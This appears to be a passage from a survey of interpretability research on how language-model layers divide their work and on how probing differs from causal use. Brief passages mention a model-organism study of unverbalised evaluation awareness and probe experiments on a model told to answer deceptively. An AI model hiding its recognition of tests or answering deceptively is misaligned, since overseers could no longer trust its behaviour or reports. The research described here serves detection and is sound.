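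Yan and colleagues ran a more systematic test on Qwen3-8B, using the same six kinds of task as Gurnee and colleagues. They counted the combinations of layer and token position at which an intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens. The ordinary Jacobian lens averaged 18.7. When they rebuilt it from only the 20 per cent of position pairs where the earlier state most affected the later one, the average rose to 22.1, although the score for multi-step facts fell slightly. The lens therefore finds intermediate concepts in a model that Anthropic did not build. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished and did not test the logit lens, so their figures don't show whether the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens on open models.

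Anyone using the lens to detect a particular thought also has to decide which words count as evidence of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readouts to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. It scored each word list by the log-probability that the lens gave to the listed words, averaged over layers from 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. It tried the list that Gurnee and colleagues had used for Claude and several other lists, from minimal to extended. A low score may mean only that the list omits the words that the lens shows. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, accepts that paper's main claims but expects the lens to be a "useful (but limited)" tool, for example for suggesting hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

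## Measuring how internal states change with depth

Besides using lenses to describe states in words, researchers compare whole layers with measurements such as how well a probe recovers grammar from each layer or how widely the states of a text spread out. Several accounts of how models divide work among their layers are based on these measurements. Most of the measurements describe the states but don't show whether the model uses the information in them.

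An early account held that language models process surface features in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes on a 24-layer version of BERT to predict eight kinds of linguistic label. Parts of speech became predictable first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing software used a separate program for each of these tasks and ran them in much the same order.

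Tenney and colleagues located each kind of information in two ways. First, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and let it learn the weights, so a large weight marks a layer that is useful to the probe. Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score. Both methods put the kinds of information in roughly the same order, but at different depths. For many tasks, scores improved most over layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights tended to be larger for layers 9 to 20. They suggest that shallow cues are enough to label most examples early, while harder examples need later layers.

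On average, simpler labels become correct in earlier layers than information about meaning, but the order can differ in individual sentences. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on a 12-layer BERT first labelled Toronto as a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, after they had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", so information about meaning came before the supposedly simpler label was right.

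### Four stages and the signs of each

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, investigated whether different layers of text-generating models serve different functions. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the altered models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions, as in the earlier test on Pythia 6.9B. Because these interventions act on whole layers, they show where a model is fragile but not what information it needs there. The researchers combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages of processing.

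They call the first stage detokenization, because it joins the pieces of words and names back together. Attention in early layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens, which is the main sign of this stage besides the fragility of the first layer. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process more exactly in Llama2-7B by patching individual components. They place it in layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces and the feedforward part combines it with the embedding of the last piece. They also built a probe that predicts from early states whether the joining has succeeded. Given one success and one failure, it ranks the success higher 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

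In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds up information about the text without getting much closer to a prediction. Lad and colleagues rely partly on earlier studies, in which probes for properties such as place and time improved rapidly over these layers. They also found that the logit lens's output gets only slightly closer to the model's final prediction during this stage.

Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through the model, where prediction neurons become common in the feedforward layers. They peak at about 85 per cent of depth. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and leaves most alone, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every token's score. The word "ensembling" reflects the idea that many neurons combine to predict the next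 token. In a test of whether the next token would be "ing", probes on several of these neurons together did better than a probe on any one of them.

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Researchers call this stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes features the prediction no longer needs. The name does not fit every model, because in some Pythia models the logit lens predictions become less certain in the final layers.

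The method for finding prediction neurons, like the logit lens, ignores what later layers do, so it would miss an early neuron that promotes a token through those layers. Some of the apparent change at the midpoint could therefore come from states moving into the coordinates of the output. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can occur at once.

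### What compression means

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the layers into three stages. In their account, a model mixes information between tokens over roughly the first 20 per cent of its depth, compresses it until about 85 per cent, and refines its prediction in the rest. They measure mixing by how evenly each token spreads its attention over the tokens it can attend to. For compression, they stack the states of all the tokens in a text into a table with one row per token. The table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on describe how far the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. From these they calculate an entropy:

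pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ²

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is zero when every state lies along one line and largest when the states spread equally in all available directions. Suppose a text has two tokens whose states are equally long and at right angles. Then p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, and H is 1 bit. If the first state becomes 100 times longer while the second stays unchanged, p₁ rises to 0.9999 and H falls to about 0.0015 bits.

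Something similar happens in real models. Many models place a special token at the start of every text, and in an early layer its state suddenly grows, often by a factor of a thousand or more. In the same layers, the entropy drops sharply and many attention heads begin to attend mainly to this first token. The token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore think that mixing largely stops.

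They tested this explanation by removing what LLaMA3 8B's first feedforward layer adds to the starting token. The token's state then stayed close to the others in size. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of attention heads fixed on the first token dropped from at least 85 per cent to zero. This is strong evidence that the token's large state causes the low entropy. But as the two-token example shows, a single large state can lower the entropy without losing any information about the other tokens. The researchers suggest that the middle layers preserve high-level context and discard redundant detail, but this would need separate evidence.

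A model can also work without a pronounced compression stage. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports no clear dip in entropy and much less attention to the first token in models with gated attention, where a gate can directly turn down an attention head's output. This is plausibly because a head with a gate does not need to attend to the first token to reduce its output.

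### Why middle layers make better embeddings

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) turned the states at each layer into embeddings (here, vectors that each represent a whole text) and used them for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. These results suggest that the middle layers do not discard much useful information about a text.

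To explain this, the researchers scored each layer in seven ways without using the tasks. Three scores measure how widely states spread, either within one text or across many. A fourth, curvature, is the average angle at which the path through successive tokens' states turns. For the remaining three, the researchers made small changes to a text, such as swapping characters. A layer scores well on these if the altered copies have similar states that remain distinct from those of other texts.

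In Pythia 410M, all seven scores were related to performance on the tasks, and one of those based on altered copies had the strongest relationship. Skean and colleagues conclude that the middle layers balance keeping information against discarding noise, while the last layer specialises in predicting the next token. Their claim about the last layer is easier to accept than their claim about the middle layers. Scores that change smoothly from layer to layer will often be related to one another, so a relationship across the layers of one small model doesn't show that low entropy makes embeddings better. Entropy also stays high throughout BERT and changes fairly little across the layers of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Both models have intermediate layers that outperform the last, so strong compression isn't necessary for this.

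The training task seems to matter more than whether the input is language. In four kinds of image model that do not predict an image piece by piece, performance rose all the way to the final layers. In an image model trained to predict the next patch, entropy dipped and performance peaked in the middle layers, much as in a language model. When a network's last states must produce a prediction of input it hasn't yet received, they may become less useful for describing the input so far.

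### From the current token to the next

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which states in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B stop describing the current token and start to predict the next one. They applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia passages and counted how often its top five tokens included the current token or the actual next token. The balance shifted from the current token to the next at around layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

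One passage about the Fourier transform contains the words "musical chord into the". At "chord", the logit lens gives "chord" in the early layers and "into" from layer 18. At "musical", it gives "musical" until layer 20 and then "instrument", which is a sensible but wrong prediction. At several other positions, the middle layers give unrelated fragments such as "lenker" and "AnchorStyles". This may be because the logit lens works poorly on middle layers, not because those layers lack content.

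Two measures that do not depend on a top-five list gave the same result. The researchers compared each state's direction with the embeddings of both tokens, and calculated how far the state had moved along the line from one embedding to the other. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B had similar transitions at somewhat different depths. In all three models the transition was gradual, and it could occur at different layers for different tokens in the same passage.

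Lys and colleagues suspected that leftover information about the current token interferes with the prediction. They trained small models that could weaken the residual stream at chosen layers, and the best version improved scores on four benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. But when they weakened the stream at only one fixed layer, the first layer worked best. Little interference could have built up by then, so the improvement is weak evidence for their explanation.

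Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the change at a similar depth by intervening on internal states instead of using a lens. They gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 144 prompts of the form "Four months from May is". Shifting the state at "May" towards that of another month changed the answer mainly when done in the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifting the state at the final word towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third. The information seems to have left the state at "May" by the time the later layers form the answer, much as grammatical number moves from noun to verb in BERT.

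### Do harder problems use more layers?

In Pythia 12B, the tuned lens's predictions settled in earlier layers for easier answers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models need more layers for harder problems, using short family stories. In the simplest, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". Harder stories involve chains of up to ten relations. The model must answer in a single token, without writing out intermediate steps.

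In every model, the logit lens began to give family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy started rising at the same layer for stories of every difficulty. In several of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it started rising several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then restored the changed word's original internal state at a single layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, this generally stopped working at an earlier layer, which suggests that the word's information had spread to other tokens by then. But longer chains of relations also make the text longer, so the effect may not come from difficulty alone.

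Two studies from 2025, one by Csordás, Manning and Potts and the other led by Yi Hu, found no sign that models use more depth for harder problems. Curth and colleagues point out that those studies defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over all the tokens of long answers, which could hide a modest effect. Their own evidence for such an effect is stronger in models trained specifically on the family task. When they retrained every matrix in GPT-2 and Pythia models, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models trained with small adjustments to only the attention matrices kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. In the logit lens, their answers appeared at about the same layer at every difficulty, though the restoration test still found that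 they used more layers to combine information in harder stories. Having to stay good at ordinary language may limit how freely a model can devote its layers to one kind of problem.

### What looped models add

In an ordinary transformer, each step a state passes through is a different layer. Looped models separate the number of steps from the layer, because they run the same block of layers several times before making a prediction. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each loop repeats the same stages, first mixing information and then refining the prediction. If the stages depended on the total number of steps, mixing would happen in early loops and refining in late ones. Two of the four models had learned this repetition during training from scratch, and their patterns of mixing were much like those of comparable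 ordinary models.

In Ouro, a model that loops through all its layers, the logit lens becomes more accurate towards the end of a loop. Its accuracy falls at the start of the next loop and then recovers, so the early layers seem to turn an almost finished prediction back into a state that the model can process again. Looping can also improve the content of the states. In another model, Huginn-0125, the accuracy of probes on multiple-choice questions rose over about the first ten loops, then levelled off.

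In three of the four models, the states settle into a cycle, with each layer producing nearly the same state on every loop. To see why, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and each loop multiplies it by ρ and adds 1. With ρ = 0.25, the number rises to 1.25, then 1.31, and approaches 1.33, but with ρ = 1 it keeps growing to 2, 3, 4 and so on. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with different values of ρ on at most 16 loops, then ran them for up to 128. At 0.25 the stages stayed the same, while at 1 they drifted and predictions worsened beyond 16 loops. Ouro, the one model of the four that never settles, also drifts when it runs for more loops than in training.

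None of this requires all three stages to occur. The looped models had no consistent compression stage, probably because some of them rescale the residual stream so often that no state can become very large. They still showed the rest of the pattern, with better embeddings in the middle of a block and better predictions at its end.

### How the division emerges in training

Natural language is too complex for researchers to calculate what an ideal predictor would do. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) therefore trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. These expand in the same way, and after three levels the result is a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The model has to predict the last token from all the earlier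 ones.

The last token is hard to predict because it may form a group with the two tokens before it or with only the one just before it. If the model knows those two tokens and the correct grouping, about two candidates remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it does not know the grouping, the uncertainty is about 1.75 bits. Early in training, the models' uncertainty levelled off near 1.75 bits, as the calculation predicts for a model that uses only nearby tokens. It fell further as the models began to represent hidden symbols that cover longer stretches of the sentence.

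Early in training, only the first layers improved the prediction. In fully trained models with 6 or 12 layers, probes recovered the most abstract symbol they tested for from about the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction. This matches the standard algorithm for such grammars, which first builds possible groups starting from the tokens and then uses the whole sentence to rule some of them out.

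Parley found a simpler arrangement when every symbol expanded into exactly three others, which made the grouping unambiguous. Each layer of a three-layer model used one more level of the grammar, and no separate half of the model refined the prediction. This suggests that ambiguity makes a model more likely to collect context before it forms a prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the two arrangements come from models of different depths, though three-layer models failed to reach the best possible prediction on the ambiguous grammar. The experiments show that next-token prediction and ambiguous structure can be enough to produce the division between collecting context and refining the prediction, but a grammar with eight symbols per level cannot show that large language models divide their layers for the same reason.

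### Is abstract content in the middle or near the end?

Parley's model, the embedding results and *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) all point to the middle layers. Bogdan trained classifiers on short phrases in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to recover from layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects were easiest to recover from layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from layers 10 to 15.

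The larger Llama-3.3-70B did not follow this steady progression. Recovery of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16 of its 80 layers, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the phrases and read the state at the last word, the original information was still recoverable, but from deeper layers than before. A simple relation can therefore appear deep in a model because it comes from far back in the text, without having become more abstract.

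In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) place abstract content in later layers. Their models learned by trial and error whether to answer "left" or "right" to four made-up words. From time to time, all the correct answers were reversed without warning. A model that has learned the hidden rule can change its answer to every word after one mistake, while a model that has only memorised pairs must relearn each pair.

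The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two hidden rules using some of the words, then tested it on the others. In the top third of the layers, its accuracy was 81 per cent in sessions where the model relearned pairs one by one and 92 per cent in sessions where it switched all its answers quickly. Differences were weaker or inconsistent in the lower and middle layers, although the made-up words could already be identified almost perfectly from those layers.

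These results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Bogdan looked for general knowledge about familiar objects, whereas Zeng and Wang looked for a rule that the model had to infer from recent history and apply in its next answer. Zeng and Wang also read the state just before the answer, where information relevant to the response should become prominent in late layers. They required the same classifier to work across different words, which is a stricter test than decodability alone.

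Their training experiment gives only limited evidence that the late layers have a special role. They trained models to encode the hidden rule in a more consistent direction. Accuracy after a reversal rose by 21 percentage points when they targeted the top third of the layers and by 17 points when they targeted the middle third, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The evidence therefore suggests that models represent different kinds of abstract content at different depths, rather than all of it in one place.

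### How far the boundaries depend on the measure

Some boundaries are sharp because of what the researchers chose to measure. In Pythia 410M, the starting token's state becomes enormous at layer 5 whatever the text, so an account based on entropy has an abrupt boundary there. The change from describing the current token to predicting the next one has no abrupt boundary. Estimates of where prediction takes over range from about halfway through the model, using prediction neurons, to about two-thirds, using lenses or interventions on months. Given the different models and methods, these estimates agree reasonably well that prediction dominates late, but they do not identify a particular layer.

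The choice of tokens can alter the result as much as the choice of formula. Haim and McNamee measured how many directions a set of states occupies, after rescaling the states so that a few very long ones could not dominate. For full stops at the ends of different passages, the number rose and fell in the early layers and then stayed fairly stable. For the varied words just before those full stops, it changed over much more of the network and often had several peaks. Untrained models had different profiles, so training produces these patterns, but neither choice of tokens is the only correct way to describe a layer.

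Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards in a GPT-style model. Switching it off later generally changed the predictions less, which fits the view that attention gathers context before the feedforward parts refine the result. But the depth at which a prediction stopped depending on further attention differed from token to token, even within one prompt. A stage boundary for the whole model may therefore be an average of very different cases that doesn't describe how the model processes any particular word.

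## Information that can be decoded but is not used

Much of the evidence about what each layer contains comes from probes. A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information but does not show whether the model uses it, and representation requires both. Experiments that test both have found some states that contain an answer the model does not give, and others that affect the model's answer even though a probe recovers little from them.

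### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a model on texts with known labels and save one state from each. Suppose the task is to tell valid conclusions (label 1) from invalid ones (label 0). Like the probes for grammatical number, this one turns the state hᵢ of text i into a weighted sum θ·hᵢ + b, and then into a probability pᵢ that the label yᵢ is 1. The language model stays unchanged while an optimiser adjusts θ and b to minimise

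loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ|θ|²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe assigns high probability to a wrong label. The second term penalises large weights so that the probe depends less on chance patterns in the training examples.

A state can have thousands of entries, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can often fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on new texts and must choose λ and the layer without looking at the test results. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, left out an older plot because it had used test accuracy to pick the best layer. The new texts should also differ in more than their wording. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained each probe on 29 of 30 patterns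 of logical argument and tested it on the one left out.

A probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), checked for this by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which label. They trained the same kind of probe on real labels, such as parts of speech, and defined its selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain much of its success. If it scores 70 per cent on the random labels instead, memorisation is a much less plausible explanation.

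A control task has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a chain of thought would recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the layers in the main results, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

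Low probe scores also need careful interpretation, because they can depend on how the researcher defines the label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") reached 99 per cent. The model predicts both players' moves, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a single direction for "mine" cannot pick out black.

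### Removing a property

Control tasks test the probe, not the model's behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues added a behavioural test. They used repeated projection to remove a property such as part of speech from BERT's states, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Lasri and colleagues later applied the same projection method to grammatical number.

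The researchers used random directions as a baseline. They also gave the erased property back as an explicit label to see whether performance recovered. If it did, the loss came from that property and not from general damage. The main lesson, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Decodability is Not Causality*, was that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how important that property is to the model.

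According to the same summary, later researchers stressed that a removal must be both complete and selective, much as Harding's test requires. These aims can conflict, because removing each extra direction erases more of the target information but may also erase other information.

### Right answers on wrong-answer trials

Removal tests whether a model uses information that it seems to need. Another approach is to look for cases where the model gets the answer wrong even though the information is present. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler in each gap, the model was right only 20 per cent of the time. About 64 per cent of its errors were other words from the list of roughly 50 possible values.

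The researchers trained probes to recover the right value on these wrong-value trials, where guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 1.9 per cent at the embedding, 8.3 per cent at layer 18 and 73.9 per cent at the final layer. With 512 tokens of filler, final-layer accuracy fell to 39.0 per cent. The probes recovered the right value much less often in a harder task, where the prompt gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first. Accuracy on that task was 35.4 per cent with the shorter filler and 12.4 per cent with the longer.

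Karim and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the right value but does not use it. This is surprising because only the unembedding comes after the final state. A simpler explanation may be that the probe is compared with the model's top answer, and choosing a top answer discards nearly all the information in the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha show the problem with a counterexample in which the right answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state contains Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1, so it always answers 0. A probe on the state gives the right answer every time the model is wrong, but the scores also retain all the information about Z, because the second score is −1 when Z is 1 and −2 when Z is 0.

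In most models, the vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has entries, so the full list of scores loses very little information, and one can usually calculate the rescaled final state from it. The useful question is therefore whether the scores of the plausible answers already favour the right one, or would after a simple correction.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two sources of information in Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that pair six names with tasks and then ask for one name's task. They trained one decoder on the final state and another on the scores of 25 candidate answers. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, they detected no advantage for the state. But the decoders' accuracies were 0.140 and 0.181, about the same as guessing among the six tasks in the prompt, so the test was too weak to rule out a real difference.

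### Is the answer already in the scores?

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. A probe on its internal states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and still reached about 0.90 when the invalid conclusions had the same words as the valid ones in a different order.

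The knowledge that seems hidden here also shows in the model's output scores. Without a probe, the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose this difference is typically 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones. The model answers "YES" to both because both differences are above 0, but a threshold of 4 would separate them. Accuracy rose to 81.0 per cent when the researchers used a threshold fitted on other patterns of argument. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.9 per cent, mostly by shifting the scores relative to the threshold.

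In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. A small part may be missing from them. In another task, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the score difference 0.59. On long paths, neither did much better than chance, so there was little sign that the model had worked out the ant's position.

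These findings are compatible with those of Karim and colleagues. The 0.739 result shows that the right value is often present in the final state, but it does not show that the model's scores lack this value. The tasks also differ in that a single threshold can correct a bias towards "YES", but not a tendency to choose a more recent value from a list of 50.

The same question arises for other reports that models contain more information than they express. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studied models that make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear projection of several small models' internal states recovered the sizes of such numbers to within about 2.3 per cent. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on internal states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic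 statistics better than the language model's written answers did. Both results show that the information is available in the internal states, but comparing it with written answers doesn't show whether it is missing from the scores. The labelled examples in the economic study also give the linear model information about the likely range of values.

Internal states often improve predictions only slightly once researchers account for the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tried to predict which answers were wrong, first from output information alone and then with internal states added. On questions about whether an identifier exists, AUROC rose by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. The identifier alone revealed most answers, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596.

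*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points or less over simple features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper suggests this is to be expected because correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so a model can be wrong without any internal state encoding the mistake. Refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so some internal state must encode it.

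Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a much larger advantage for internal states. They used 50 questions to calculate the average difference between a model's states after right and wrong answers, then chose the answer whose state lay furthest along that direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was 46 per cent accurate on science questions, while choosing by internal state was 59 per cent accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29 to 80 per cent.

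However, the direction was learned from 50 labelled examples, whereas the probabilities used none. In three smaller models, a direction learned from science questions improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points, while one learned from TruthfulQA itself improved them by 38 to 45. The TruthfulQA direction may reflect how correct answers in that test are usually worded. Villuri and colleagues' results give reason for this concern, because ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat their probes when models wrote free answers. Armstrong and colleagues also used their science direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question. Accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent, although choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have raised it to 46.7. They attribute this to the different format of the answers.

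### Why unused information is common

A model that answers a question about one object usually processes everything around it too. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that accept images and text, and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes recovered nearly every property of the scene from the models' internal states, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The scores for "yes" and "no" mostly revealed things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. As the researchers included more of the model's scores, they could also predict the sphere's material and size.

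Carrying unused information is not a malfunction, because the model processes each question without access to the next one, and its layers add to the residual stream without clearing it. Information that has no effect on "yes" may matter if the user then asks what the sphere is made of. A claim that a model does not use some information therefore needs to specify the task and the token at which the researchers measured the effect.

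### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

A probe may also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. To separate the two, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 16,384 directions, called features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active to degree fᵢ in a given state h, then a probe with weights w gives

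w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

In one study, researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and examined a probe that separates true from false statements in the model. They ranked features by how closely each one aligns with the probe (|w·dᵢ|), and again by how much a small change in each one would shift the model's score for "True" relative to "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

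Removing between 16 and 54 features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features affected the probe's output more than the shared features did. The gap in changed answers narrowed when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

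This probe reads something relevant, since removing its whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers. But alignment alone is a poor way to judge features, because a feature can match the probe closely and hardly ever be active. When the researchers also took activity into account, 16 features chosen using the probe changed 17.6 per cent of the answers. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

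Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a readable direction begins to affect behaviour. Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At every size, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards. The output scores took much longer to reflect the answer, rising from 0.524 to 0.909 by the end of training in the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding the probe's direction to the state had no more effect than adding a random one in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all early in training, it pushed the model away from the right answer.

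Features may become readable before they become steerable, but Xun's results are inconclusive. The tasks were simple contrasts in answer format, and a property that can be decoded almost perfectly from a barely trained model may closely track the wording of the prompt. Xun also used the simplest possible intervention, adding a single vector at a single place. The effects stayed flat at every strength Xun tried, but the measurements were noisier in larger models. In the two largest, even the biggest effect found anywhere in the study would have been too small to detect.

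Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia models much more successfully. Whenever their probe disagreed with the model, they pushed the state from the model's answer towards the probe's, by half the state's length. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 56 of 298 at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at the end of training. At step 8,000, pushing towards the right answer regardless of the probe's answer corrected 239 of the 298 errors. So the model could be steered by then, and the probe-guided pushes may have corrected fewer errors because the probe often chose the wrong target. Even successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses a direction, since pushing along an unused direction can also change the answer.

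The best direction for reading a property is not necessarily the best one for changing it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identified the directions in which a change to one token's state most affects processing at that token and the next seven, then trained probes that could use only those directions. Across 50 concepts, these probes were substantially better than ordinary probes for steering and almost as good at detecting the concept. The ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that have little effect on later processing.

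### States that matter although a probe reads little

The opposite mismatch is clearest in an image model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and produces its answer from an extra summary token.

The researchers ran the model on an image with two shapes, A and B, and on a copy without B. They copied the state at A from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though shape A is the same in both images. The state at A must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image, but linear probes could not recover the exact count from such states at those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these states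 with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

The middle-layer patches seem to hold a rough or partial count. Copying one patch from an image with three shapes into a version with a single shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. A probe for the exact number would score poorly on such a state even if the model uses it. A linear probe on one patch would also miss information that is spread over several patches or stored in a nonlinear form. The result is good evidence that a state with a poor probe score can still affect the answer, but it does not show that the state lacks information about the count.

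### Why removing information may have no effect

At the summary token, probes recovered the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the middle layers on, but replacing the token's state with a copied one changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention is still writing to the summary token from the other patches, so later layers can overwrite the copied state. The result therefore does not show that the model ignores the count stored there. Similarly, if researchers erase information at one token in a language model, a later layer could retrieve it from another token.

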